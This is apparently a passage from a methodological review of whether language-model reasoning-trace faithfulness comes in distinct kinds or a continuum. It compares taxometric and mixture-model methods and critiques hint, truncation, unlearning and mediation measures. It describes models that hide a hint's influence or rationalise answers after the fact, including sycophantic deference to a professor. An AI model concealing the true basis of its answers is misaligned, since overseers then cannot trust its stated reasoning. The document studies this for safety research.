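Older studies favoured taxa far more often. Of 185 findings from studies that did not use the CCFI, 57.8 per cent favoured a taxon, compared with 16.7 per cent of findings from studies that used it. The change is clearest for schizotypy, where 29 of 33 findings obtained without the CCFI supported Meehl's taxon, compared with one of 11 obtained with it. Haslam and colleagues conclude that schizotypy is probably a continuum.

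They also consider whether the newer studies might be missing small taxa. If so, studies with larger samples should find more taxa and have higher CCFIs, but their CCFIs were slightly lower, and the difference was not significant. Clinical samples, in which mental disorders are much more common, also did not have higher CCFIs than samples of the general public (0.401 against 0.410).

These 317 findings may not mean that faithfulness is a continuum too, because nearly all of them are about differences between people. A person's level of anxiety or extraversion may have many small causes, and Ruscio and Wang note that causes which simply add up tend to produce a continuum. A taxon may instead arise from one specific cause, or from several that matter only once they pass a threshold. Nobody knows which applies to reasoning traces. A model might work out an answer in its text or copy one from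 the prompt, much as some of Zhao and colleagues' small models learned a grammatical rule and others a shortcut. Haslam and colleagues speculate that the few human taxa tend to involve learned patterns of behaviour that draw people in, such as gambling and drinking. If that is right, most personality traits may be a poor guide to systems whose behaviour comes from training.

A doubtful prior would matter less if the test were accurate. Suppose a researcher gave a taxon in faithfulness an 18 per cent chance, based on the 53 of 293 unambiguous findings in psychology that favoured a taxon. If a taxometric analysis were 98 per cent accurate for both taxonic and dimensional structures, a result favouring a taxon would raise that chance to about 92 per cent. With even prior odds, the same result would raise it to 98 per cent. These calculations are illustrative, and accuracy on real traces could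 be much lower.

### Rating scales and groups that vary inside

Hidegkuti and De Boeck give some reason to expect lower accuracy. They simulated questionnaires with 11 items and four possible answers to each, for 400 people in two equal groups, with 20 data sets for each of several set-ups. When one group scored higher and people within a group did not otherwise differ, the CCFI detected the groups in 84 per cent of data sets with MAXCOV and in all of them with MAMBAC. When people within each group also varied in their underlying level, it detected the groups in 10 per cent of data sets with MAXCOV and in none with MAMBAC.

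Judging by its graphs, L-Mode performed well on most of the set-ups but not on this one. DIMCAT, a rival approach that fits and compares explicit statistical models, also performed poorly here, choosing the correct model in at most 5 per cent of the data sets. These failures matter because a faithfulness taxon would most plausibly have members that vary, as in this set-up.

Defenders of the method can reply that the indicators were too weak. The published settings imply that, even before the four-point scale made the answers coarser, the groups differed on each item by about 1.1 standard deviations when people within them were alike and by just under 1 when they varied, both below the recommended 1.25. In Ruscio and colleagues' simulations, where almost every indicator met that standard, accuracy was high even though many groups varied internally. But weak items don't fully explain the results,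 because MAMBAC did perfectly with items nearly as weak when the groups were uniform. Coarse scores and variation within groups seem especially harmful together.

Both approaches look for groups in the indicators that a researcher supplies, but the taxometric procedures also assume that one group scores higher. Hidegkuti and De Boeck included groups that had the same overall level but scored high on different items. MAMBAC's CCFI never detected these groups, and MAXCOV's detected them in at most a quarter of the data sets, whereas DIMCAT found them every time. Reasoning traces could form similar groups. If traces in one group acknowledged hints but their steps had little effect on the answer, and traces in another had steps that affected the answer but didn't mention hints, the two groups' combined scores might be similar.

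### The choice of indicators and cases

The CCFI makes it harder for researchers to interpret a curve as supporting the answer they prefer, but they still choose which indicators to use, how to prepare them and which results to report. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that these choices leave room for bias.

They did find that one or two poor indicators have little effect on accuracy. When they halved the group separation on one indicator, the CCFI was still correct for 94.8 per cent of samples, and with two such indicators for 93.8 per cent. Removing the weak indicators helped to identify groups but led to more false reports of groups in continuous data, so overall accuracy fell slightly. They still advise researchers to drop indicators known to be poor. The simulation also did not cover indicators that look valid but measure the wrong thing. For instance, if all three scores tracked question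 difficulty, a sharp divide between easy and hard questions could be mistaken for a divide between faithful and unfaithful traces.

The selection of cases can create false groups in a taxometric analysis, just as it can create false peaks in a histogram. Haslam and colleagues checked studies that had combined distinct samples and found no significant effect on the CCFI, although values were marginally higher where researchers had picked two subgroups from one sample and discarded the rest. The danger may be greater with language models, because experimenters often choose tasks that they expect to give contrasting results. A taxometric analysis of traces would be more convincing if it found the same boundary within one type of task.

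### Only two structures in the comparison

The CCFI is a ratio, so it shows which of the two simulations fits better but not whether either fits well. Misfits of 0.06 and 0.02 give a CCFI of 0.75, but so do misfits of 0.60 and 0.20, where the real curve is far from both simulations. Ruscio therefore recommends the CCFI as a supplement to inspecting the curves. If the real curve resembles neither simulation, or the two simulated curves are indistinguishable, the analysis is inconclusive.

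The standard taxometric comparison is between two groups, each of which may vary internally, and one or more continua with no groups. If the data have some other structure, inspection will not necessarily reveal it. For example, traces might fall into three groups: those in which the model works out its answer, those in which it justifies an answer it already had, and those it pads with text unrelated to either. A high CCFI would then correctly suggest that there is a boundary somewhere, but it would not show how many groups there are. Mixture models, including latent-class and factor mixture models, let a researcher compare different numbers of groups directly, but they require stronger assumptions about the scores within each group.

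## How do mixture models test for kinds, and what can they not tell apart?

A researcher using a mixture model specifies how hidden groups would produce the scores, does the same for a continuum, and checks which account makes the data more probable. Taxometric procedures can leave most of these details open because they need only averages and covariances. Specifying the details lets the researcher analyze yes-or-no indicators too, but incorrect details may lead to the wrong answer.

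### Three models of the same scores

Suppose an experimenter again scores each of 1,000 reasoning traces on three measures, but each score is now only yes or no. The scores record whether truncating the trace changes the answer, whether inserting a mistake changes it, and whether the trace credits a hint.

A latent class model explains test results by class membership alone. Each class has its own probability of a yes on each test. The model assumes that tests are unrelated within a class, so if a trace is known to be faithful, the result of one test doesn't help predict the next. Statisticians call this assumption local independence. A latent profile model is the version for graded scores, in which each class has its own average and spread on every indicator.

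A factor model has no groups. Each trace has a position on a continuum, and researchers usually assume that these positions follow a bell curve. The equivalent for yes-or-no indicators is an item response model, also known as a latent trait model, in which

log-odds of a yes = *b* + *w* × position on the continuum

Each test has its own *b*, which is higher when a yes is more common, and its own *w*, which is higher when the result depends more on the continuum.

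A factor mixture model has groups and a continuum within each group, which is probably the structure a faithfulness taxon would have. Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, built one for yes-or-no data. On 21,574 sets of answers to 16 items in the US National Long Term Care Survey, it fitted much better than either classes or a continuum alone.

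### Fitting a latent class model

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the data. For a latent class model, its logarithm is

log-likelihood = Σ(traces) ln [ Σ(classes) η × Π(tests) π^*x* × (1 − π)^(1 − *x*) ]

where η is the share of traces in a class, π is the probability of a yes on a test in that class, and *x* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The exponents act as a switch, so a yes contributes π and a no contributes 1 − π. Multiplying across tests is legitimate only under local independence.

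Suppose half the traces are faithful and have a 0.8 chance of a yes on each of three tests, while the rest have a 0.2 chance. The probability of three yeses is then 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26. Out of 1,000 traces, about 260 will have three yeses, 240 two, 240 one and 260 none.

A researcher who has only these counts can recover the classes with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess, such as two equal classes with a 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of a yes. The expectation step uses the guess to calculate the probability that each trace belongs to the higher class, which is 0.77 for traces with three yeses, 0.60 for two, 0.40 for one and 0.23 for none. The maximisation step uses these probabilities as weights, so a trace with three yeses counts as 0.77 of a trace in the higher class and 0.23 of one in the lower. The weighted share of yeses in the higher class is now 0.66.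 Repeating the two steps gives 0.72, 0.77 and 0.79, and the estimate settles at 0.80.

No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can get stuck. If the initial guess were 0.5 for both classes, every trace would have an even chance of belonging to either, and nothing would change. Gollini and Murphy also warn that the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the best result.

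The final fractions are the posterior membership probabilities. In this example they are 0.98 for traces with three yeses, 0.80 for two, 0.20 for one and 0.02 for none. If the model is right, 98 per cent of the traces with three yeses belong to the faithful class.

However, a continuum could have produced the same counts. Suppose there are no groups. Each trace has its own log-odds of a yes, which is the same for all three tests, and these log-odds follow a bell curve across traces with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. The expected counts are again 260, 240, 240 and 260. The algorithm would find the same two classes and assign the same 0.98, so a membership probability close to 1 is no evidence that the classes exist.

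### How many indicators the models need

Three yes-or-no tests cannot separate these explanations because they provide too little information. With *k* tests there are 2^*k* possible patterns of results. The proportions of these patterns add up to 1, so only 2^*k* − 1 proportions are independent. A two-class model has 2*k* + 1 parameters, which are a probability for each test in each class and the size of one class. An item response model with one continuum has 2*k* parameters, a *b* and a *w* for each test. Gollini and Murphy's factor mixture model, with two groups, one continuum and the same *w* values in both groups, has 3*k* + 1.

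| Yes-or-no indicators | Independent proportions | Continuum | Two classes | Two-class factor mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 | 11 | 16 |

With two indicators, the researcher must estimate five unknowns from three independent proportions, so infinitely many pairs of classes fit equally well. Three indicators are just enough to estimate two classes, but the model can reproduce almost any results in which the indicators tend to agree, so a good fit is uninformative. With four indicators, six proportions are left over to check the model's predictions.

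With a fourth test of the same kind, about 154 of the 1,000 traces in the example should have two yeses and two noes if there are two groups. The continuum that matched the groups on three tests predicts about 187, because it has more traces in the middle.

A model with groups can still match that continuum exactly. Three classes containing roughly 30, 40 and 30 per cent of the traces, with a 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89 chance of a yes respectively, would produce the same proportions for all 16 patterns. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a common way to fit a continuum, also replaces the bell curve with a few points that have fixed weights, and Gollini and Murphy note that the result is itself a finite mixture. They used six points in one of their illustrations.

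A model may also lack a unique solution even when there are at least as many proportions as parameters. With three classes and four yes-or-no tests, there are 14 parameters and 15 proportions, but many different sets of parameter values fit equally well.

### Choosing between models

Adding a class can never make the best possible fit worse, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

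BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of cases)

Researchers select the model with the lowest BIC. With 1,000 traces, an extra parameter must improve the first term by more than 6.9 points to lower the BIC. In the four-test example with two real groups, the two-class model has one more parameter than the continuum and fits better by about 12 points on average, so BIC will usually favour the two-class model. With 300 traces, the average advantage is only about 4 points and the penalty for the extra parameter is 5.7, so BIC would tend to favour the continuum even though the groups are real.

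The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test uses simulation to choose the number of classes. To decide between one class and two, the researcher fits both models and records how much better the two-class model fits. The researcher then simulates many data sets from the fitted one-class model, fits both models to each, and records the improvement. If fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated improvements are as large as the real one, the researcher rejects one class and compares two with three. The usual statistical tables don't apply here because a class of size zero has no meaningful probabilities to estimate, so the simulations replace them. Rejecting one class shows that the one-class model fits badly, which could be because there are two groups or because the model gives its single class the wrong shape.

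Padgett and Tipton (2020), in *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators*, simulated three classes of people answering ten questions with five ordered responses. They treated the responses as categories in some models and as continuous scores in others. In the conditions where one of the five responses went unused, BIC picked three classes in 98 to 100 per cent of the data sets with the categorical models, and the bootstrapped test did so in 58 to 83 per cent. With the continuous models, neither criterion picked three classes in any of these conditions, so the mistake about the type of data mattered far more than the choice of criterion.

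### Skewed data from a single population

The best-known error of mixture models is finding more than one class in a single skewed population. A normal curve is symmetric, so a model made of normal curves can fit a long upper tail better by adding a small class of high scorers. The criteria above count the better fit in favor of the extra class, whether it comes from a real class or only from skew.

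Bauer and Curran drew attention to this problem in 2003. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues repeated and extended the 2003 simulations in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (2020). Every data set contained a single group of simulated people, each measured five times, and the models could divide them into classes with different trajectories. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each criterion wrongly preferred two classes. The skewed data had a skewness of 1.6, which is common in social science.

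| Sample size | BIC, normal data | BIC, skewed data | Bootstrapped test, normal data | Bootstrapped test, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 32 | 3 | 2 |
| 200 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 800 | 3 | 41 | 3 | 41 |
| 3,200 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |

A larger sample eliminates BIC's errors when the data are normal, but when the data are skewed, both criteria get worse as the sample grows, because more cases make it clearer that a single normal curve fits poorly. This is a particular danger in work on language models, where an experimenter can easily generate thousands of traces and some of the scores are heavily skewed.

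One remedy is to give each class a more flexible shape. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues used a curve that could be both skewed and heavy-tailed, BIC did not select two classes in any condition. But a researcher has to know to use that curve, because BIC may not select it. In the largest skewed samples, the model with the lowest average BIC had two classes and heavy-tailed but symmetrical curves, so someone who used BIC to choose both the shape and the number of classes would still have reported two groups. In real reading scores from 3,856 young children, BIC selected four, five or six classes depending on the shape assumed for each class.

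According to Guerra-Peña and colleagues, Bauer and Curran found that spurious classes can also come from two other errors, modeling the relationships between variables within a class incorrectly and treating a curved relationship as a straight line. For example, removing steps from a trace might have little effect on the answer until faithfulness is fairly high, and a large effect after that. A model that allows only straight lines could fit this bend with one class for the flat part and another for the steep part.

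### Classes and factors with the same covariances

Researchers can't avoid assumptions about shape by looking only at how the indicators covary, because groups and continua can produce identical covariances. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 2 points on average on every score, and the scores are unrelated within each group. The covariance formula used in taxometric analysis then gives any two scores a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. In a model with one continuous factor, the covariance is the product of the two scores' loadings, where a loading is the amount a score rises for each standard deviation of the factor. If every loading is 1, the covariance is also 1.

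The match holds for groups of any size and separation. If a proportion *P* of cases belong to one group and the groups differ by *D* on a score, a loading of *D* × √(*P*(1 − *P*)) on a single factor gives the same covariances. More generally, a model with *G* classes can produce the same covariances as one with *G* − 1 factors, because two group averages define a line, three define at most a plane, and each further group adds at most one dimension. If the averages of three groups lie along a line, one factor is enough.

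Finding that one strong factor underlies several measures of faithfulness would not be evidence against kinds, because two groups would also produce that factor.

Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the Relation Between the Linear Factor Model and the Latent Profile*, point out that the equivalence doesn't generally hold when researchers fit the two models to the full distribution of scores by maximum likelihood. Even the models' estimates of the covariances then differ. The data can therefore support one model over the other, but the evidence comes from the shape of the distribution, so a researcher who assumes the wrong shape can misinterpret it.

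### Indicators that overlap

Local independence fails whenever two indicators are related for a reason other than group membership. Suppose two of the four tests are verdicts from language-model judges that read the same trace. The judges may agree more often than faithfulness alone would explain, perhaps because both tend to pass vaguely worded traces. A latent class model can account for related indicators only by dividing cases into classes, so it may add a spurious class of traces that pass both judges and fail the other tests. Gollini and Murphy warn that the model will then overestimate the number of groups.

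Variation within a group has the same effect. If some faithful traces are more faithful than others, the most faithful ones will tend to get a yes on every test, and the mixture model may split one real class into "very faithful" and "fairly faithful" classes.

A factor mixture model can account for such relations through the continuum inside each group, but it needs more indicators. With four yes-or-no tests, the version in the table estimates 13 parameters from the 15 proportions, and one that lets *w* differ between the groups would need to estimate 17. The number of classes also depends on how much variation the researcher allows within them. The same traces might fit three uniform classes, two classes that vary a little, or one that varies a lot.

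When the statistical models fit about equally well, researchers need other evidence to choose between them. A division into classes is more credible if it predicts something the researcher did not use to find it. For example, classes found from the three behavioural tests might differ in whether the language model's answer was fixed before it wrote the first sentence. This would be only partial support, because the two ends of a continuum would differ in the same direction. A sudden change between the classes would be more convincing than a difference in their averages.

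### Structures that are partly kinds and partly continua

*Kinds versus continua* (2016), a review of statistical methods for studying the structure of mental disorders, concludes that the hypotheses of kinds and continua could both be true or both be false. Factor mixture models, for example, combine the two by describing groups with continua inside them.

The review also covers grade-of-membership models, in which a single case can belong partly to several classes. A trace that mixes reasoning and rationalisation might belong 80 per cent to the faithful class and 20 per cent to the unfaithful class. This differs from a posterior membership probability of 0.80, which means that the trace belongs wholly to one class and the researcher is 80 per cent sure which.

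A further possibility comes from network analysis and from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. On these accounts, a construct may be continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. A standard equation illustrates how that could happen. Let *x* be the severity of a person's symptoms, *h* the stress the person is under, and *r* how strongly the symptoms reinforce one another, as when worry disturbs sleep and poor sleep increases worry. Then

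rate of change of *x* = *h* + *r* × *x* − *x*³

If *r* is zero or negative, each level of stress has one resting level of symptoms, which rises without a jump as stress increases. If *r* is 1, a person's symptoms can settle at either of two levels when *h* is between about −0.38 and 0.38. A person at the lower level jumps to the higher one as stress passes the top of that range. Severity is therefore a continuum for people with weak feedback and close to a pair of categories for people with strong feedback, so a survey that pools them has no single structure.

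One language model's reasoning traces might range smoothly from ignored to used while another's fall into two groups. An analysis of the combined traces would then describe neither model, so it would be safer to analyze each model separately first.

*Kinds versus continua* recommends going beyond one-off surveys by measuring the same individual repeatedly and by running experiments. Both are easier with a language model than with a patient. An experimenter can run the same prompt hundreds of times, or strengthen a hint in small steps and see whether the model's use of its reasoning changes gradually or all at once.

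### Mixture models or taxometric analysis?

Taxometric analysis and mixture models fail in different circumstances, so the better choice depends on the data. Lubke and Miller (2014), in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, argue that researchers should pick the method whose assumptions best match what they already know about their indicators. They also show why the answer depends on the sample and its symptoms. A symptom that is common among patients in a clinic may be too rare in the general population to be informative there, and the same disorder may look different in each. Similarly, a hint that nearly every model credits could not help distinguish one trace from another.

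Taxometric analysis suits graded scores with an unknown or awkward distribution, because the CCFI compares them with simulated data that have the same distribution. A mixture model works better for yes-or-no results, for three or more groups, and for groups that differ in their pattern of scores but not their overall level. In Hidegkuti and De Boeck's simulations, the taxometric procedures mostly missed this last type of group.

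Running both taxometric and clustering analyses is sensible, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 14 articles on autism, ADHD and language disorders, six of which also used latent-class, latent-profile or other clustering methods. The clustering results mostly supported groups, as the taxometric results did. But in four of the six, the sample may have combined people recruited separately as patients and as healthy volunteers, which can lead either method to indicate two groups when there is only a continuum. The clearest disagreement came from an ADHD study without this problem, in which taxometric analysis favoured a continuum and clustering suggested subgroups.

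## Are existing measures of faithfulness good enough for such a test?

Taxometric analysis and mixture models both need several scores for each reasoning trace, and the scores must reflect the same property. Young (2026) points out in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that hint tests routinely rely on a single classifier. Young's hint test produced 10,276 traces in which a hint changed the model's answer, and Young applies three classifiers to all of them.

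### Three classifiers, one set of traces

The simplest classifier is a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and a trace passes if it contains any of them. The second is a pipeline that applies the same list, then has three language models vote on the traces that match no pattern. The third classifier is the language-model judge from the hint test, Claude Sonnet 4, which passes a trace only if the hint was a reason for the answer.

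Overall, 74.4 per cent of the traces pass the pattern list, 82.6 per cent pass the pipeline, and 69.7 per cent pass the judge. However, Young's figures for the separate types of hint imply that about 82 per cent pass the pattern list, not 74.4. The figures by hint type for the pipeline and the judge do match their overall figures, so a closer comparison has to use those two measures.

The choice between the pipeline and the judge changes which models look faithful. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first under the pipeline (98.9 per cent) to seventh under the judge (68.3 per cent), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90, because there are so few models. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8 per cent under the pipeline and 74.8 per cent under the judge, but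 it scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study, which used a different prompt and a different version of the model.

Young gives a typical example of the pipeline and the judge disagreeing. A model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after a careful look at the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The pipeline passes this trace because it mentions the professor, but the judge fails it because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer.

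### One scale with two cut-offs

Young concludes that the classifiers measure two different things, mention and dependence, under one name. They could instead be measuring one thing to different standards. If the pipeline and the judge apply a lenient and a strict cut-off to a single scale of acknowledgement, hardly any traces should pass the strict cut-off but fail the lenient one.

The table below sorts the traces by the two verdicts. It also gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance:

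κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two classifiers with different pass rates cannot agree perfectly, so the last column, calculated from Young's counts, gives κ as a percentage of the highest value their pass rates allow.

| Type of hint | Both pass | Only pipeline passes | Only judge passes | Neither passes | κ | κ as % of maximum |
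|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 | 93 |
| Model's earlier answer (consistency) | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 | 28 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 | 46 |
| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 0.42 | 46 |
| Unethical information | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 0.35 | 53 |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, the counts fit a single scale with two cut-offs. Only 2 traces pass the judge but fail the pipeline, whereas about 30 would if the verdicts were unrelated. This hint type still has the lowest κ of the five because the cut-offs are so far apart. About 97 per cent of the traces pass the pipeline and 54 per cent pass the judge, and with those pass rates κ could not have exceeded 0.064. A single scale would produce almost exactly the observed κ, even though that κ looks like the best evidence for two constructs.

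If there is a single scale, the 883 traces between the two cut-offs, 43 per cent of the total, fall in its middle. So many traces there would be surprising if acknowledgement of the professor came in two well-separated kinds.

Metadata hints fit a single scale less neatly. The judge is more lenient here, passing 146 more traces than the pipeline. If the two classifiers applied different cut-offs on the same scale without error, the judge alone would pass 146 traces and the pipeline alone would pass none, but the actual counts are 297 and 151. Young's explanation is that the judge accepts indirect references, such as a remark that an answer fits "the expected format", which contain none of the pipeline's keywords. The voting models may also have missed late references, since they saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace.

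A small gap between two classifiers' pass rates can mislead. On grader hints, the gap is only 2.9 percentage points, but the classifiers disagree about 543 of 2,829 traces, or 19 per cent. The gap is small because the 230 disagreements in one direction offset most of the 313 in the other. Young suggests that models tend either to embrace these hints fully or to ignore them fully, which would be a division into kinds. If that were right, both classifiers should find nearly every trace easy to classify and rarely disagree.

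The changes in ranking are also mixed evidence. Qwen's fall fits a single scale, since most of its traces could mention the hint while fewer credit it. OLMo's rise is harder to explain, because the judge passes 81.0 per cent of its traces and the pipeline passes 71.9 per cent. If the judge only applied a stricter cut-off on the same scale, it could not pass more traces than the pipeline. Perhaps an unusually large share of OLMo's traces involve metadata hints, for which the judge is more lenient than the pipeline.

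### Why hidden classes would fit too

None of these counts rules out two classes of trace, because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the judge is always right about the professor's opinion, so that 1,097 traces credit the professor and 937 do not. The pipeline would produce exactly the first row of the table if it passed 99.8 per cent of the traces that credit the professor and 94.2 per cent of those that don't. It might pass so many of the second group because nearly all of them mention the professor somewhere. To produce the metadata row, it would have to pass 72 per cent of one class and 33 per cent of the other.

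A continuum with noisy classifiers can also reproduce the metadata row. It has three adjustable parameters, the two cut-offs and the amount of noise, and the row contains only three independent proportions, so some setting will always fit. Two verdicts per trace are enough to reject the hypothesis of a single scale with perfect classifiers, but nobody holds that hypothesis.

Adding the pattern list as a third indicator does not help. A trace that matches the list automatically passes the pipeline, so two of the eight combinations of verdicts can never occur. The other six give only five independent proportions, too few to estimate the seven parameters of a two-class model. The overlap also violates the model's assumption of local independence.

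Young ran each prompt once, at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. One trace per prompt is not enough to distinguish prompts that always produce an acknowledgement from prompts that only sometimes do.

The labels also cover only runs in which the hint changed the answer, about a third of the roughly 30,000 that the design called for. That makes sense for calculating a faithfulness rate, but it may exclude many of the intermediate cases that are most important to count when testing for kinds. For example, a hint that raises the probability of B from 10 to 40 per cent has influenced the model even if another option is still more likely.

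The filter may also let in the wrong traces. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, and on a four-option question, a switch unrelated to what the hint says would land on the hinted option about a third of the time. The trace would then count as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though what the hint says had no influence on the answer. Enough of these traces could form a spurious class.

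Another way to get more indicators from the data is to treat each model-question pair as a case and the model's response to each of the five hints as an indicator. But the average pair has only 1.7 influenced answers out of a possible five, so the filter leaves too many gaps.

### Do acknowledgement and dependence go together?

Young's classifiers all work from the text of a trace, and none tests whether the model used it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compares the two families of measures on three small models. At least 80 per cent of the influenced traces did not mention the hint. Replacing these traces with three dots changed the answer for more than 20 per cent of them in many settings, and for 60 per cent in one.

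They also used an unlearning test, in which they retrained the model to make one reasoning step less likely and checked whether its answer changed. By this measure, at least half of the eligible silent traces from the smallest Llama model contained a step that affected the answer. Gemma 3 4B had the opposite profile, with more traces passing the three-dots test and fewer passing the unlearning test.

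A trace can therefore fail an acknowledgement test and pass a dependence test. But the comparison doesn't show how often the two families of tests agree, because it covers only traces that failed to mention the hint. Suppose 40 per cent of these traces pass a dependence test. If 40 per cent of the traces that do mention the hint also pass, the measures are unrelated, but if 80 per cent pass, they are fairly good indicators of a common property.

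Even the two dependence tests are hard to compare on the same trace, because the unlearning test works only on traces where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. Most of those traces should fail the three-dots test.

More informative is a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into two parts:

direct effect = rise in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is in the prompt but the trace comes from a prompt without it

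indirect effect = rise in that probability when the prompt has no hint but the trace comes from a prompt with one

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every model and task, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The trace that argues from bond energies to B would be an example. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints and smaller for a pattern of black squares. The published version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* concludes only that missing hint words alone do not prove a trace unfaithful.

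Both effects are averages over many examples, so they cannot show whether every trace carries part of a hint's influence or some traces carry all of it. The calculation starts with a difference for each example, and the distribution of those differences would be more useful here than the mean.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared the families of measures across models. They gave hinted science questions to two models and kept the examples in which the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of its traces, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3 per cent. They then measured how much the distribution of answers shifted when they blocked the model's attention to its reasoning. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's answers depended less on its reasoning than the other model's did. Other measures, based on how sensitive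 the answer is to small changes in the internal representation of the prompt and of the reasoning, ranked the models in the same order as acknowledgement did.

Jia and colleagues attribute the reversed result to a bias in the measure, but the result may be accurate. A model that openly defers to the professor can read the professor's opinion in the prompt, so it may not need its reasoning. In any case, the comparison covers only two models, so an irrelevant measure would rank them in the same order as acknowledgement does half the time.

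A single measure can also have parts that change independently. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* scores unfaithfulness as the share of a model's dependence on earlier steps that the trace's logic does not explain. When the experimenters gave a model the answers to a set of mathematics problems and told it not to mention them, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent, while unfaithfulness over the whole trace fell slightly. When they instead supplied a hidden outline of the reasoning, unfaithfulness over the whole trace rose from 17.7 to 18.9 per cent and barely changed at the answer. Which intervention appears to make the model less faithful therefore depends on whether unfaithfulness is measured at the answer or over the whole trace.

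### Agreement among dependence measures

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether scores on different dependence measures improve together. Contextual measures alter the text of a trace, for example by truncating it, and parametric measures alter the model through unlearning. The researchers trained three small models to prefer traces that scored well on one measure, then scored the trained models' traces on the other measures.

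Training on the parametric measure raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48. Training on one of four contextual measures raised scores on another less often, in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on the mistake test lowered scores on a paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 comparisons. This may be because a trace scores well on the mistake test if changing the trace's content changes the answer, and on the paraphrasing test if changing only its wording leaves the answer the same.

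These results suggest that dependence measures have something in common, but measures that improve together under training may not correlate across traces. On one of the two sets of questions, every version of the training also made the models more accurate, and such a general improvement could raise several otherwise unrelated scores. Of the 20 traces with the largest parametric gains, no more than three were among the 20 with the largest gains on any one contextual measure.

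Some measures are instead too similar. On logic questions, truncating a trace gave almost the same average score as replacing all of it with dots, for all three untrained models. Both tests remove text, so a study that counted them as two indicators would probably be counting one indicator twice.

Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their comparison because the results depend heavily on how a classifier recognises an acknowledgement of the hint. They report that roughly 95 per cent of parametrically faithful traces are also contextually faithful. That percentage does not show that the two measures agree unless it is clearly lower among traces that are not parametrically faithful.

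### Human labels

Human judgement does not clearly offer a standard against which to check these measures. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts read more than 1,000 traces and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps or a one-sided case for the chosen option. They agreed closely (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not settle, so these figures describe a negotiated consensus. The experts also could not observe the process that produced each answer, and a model whose trace skips a step may still have used every line it wrote.

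Dependence tests agree poorly with these labels. Across the 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions, the median κ is 0.20 for the mistake test and 0.05 for truncation, and truncation does worse than chance in seven of the 16. Some of these figures are noisy because one set contains only 78 questions. A language model that judged whole traces did much better, with a κ of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra questions. This result is less impressive because the judge read the same text as the experts and its instructions described unfaithfulness in the same two categories, post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning.

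Measures based on reading a trace agree with one another to some extent, as do measures based on intervening on it. But the two groups agree only weakly with each other wherever anyone has checked. The simplest interpretation is that acknowledgement and dependence are separate properties, though poor measurement of a single property would produce much the same pattern.

Correlations offer a cheap check before any test for kinds. Suppose a proportion *P* of traces belong to a taxon, and the two groups differ by *D* standard deviations on each of two indicators that are unrelated within groups. Across all the traces, the indicators will then correlate at

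*r* = *P*(1 − *P*)*D*² ÷ (1 + *P*(1 − *P*)*D*²)

With equal groups and the usual minimum separation of 1.25, *r* is 0.28. If only 10 per cent of traces are in the taxon, *r* falls to 0.12. So if an acknowledgement score and a dependence score correlate at about zero in a large sample, they are unlikely to be useful indicators of the same taxon. A researcher could still look for kinds of acknowledgement and kinds of dependence separately.

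### What an adequate study would need

A suitable study would score the same traces on at least four indicators, with two or more from each family. The table lists one possible set.

| Indicator | Family | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate the trace | Dependence | Fall in the probability of the original answer |
| Insert a mistake | Dependence | Fall in that probability, averaged over mistakes at several steps |
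| Unlearn a step | Dependence | Share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer |
| Rate the credit given to the hint | Acknowledgement | 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention, 2 for a reason to recheck, 3 for open deference |
| Identify the hint from the trace alone | Acknowledgement | Probability that a second model picks the right hint from a list |

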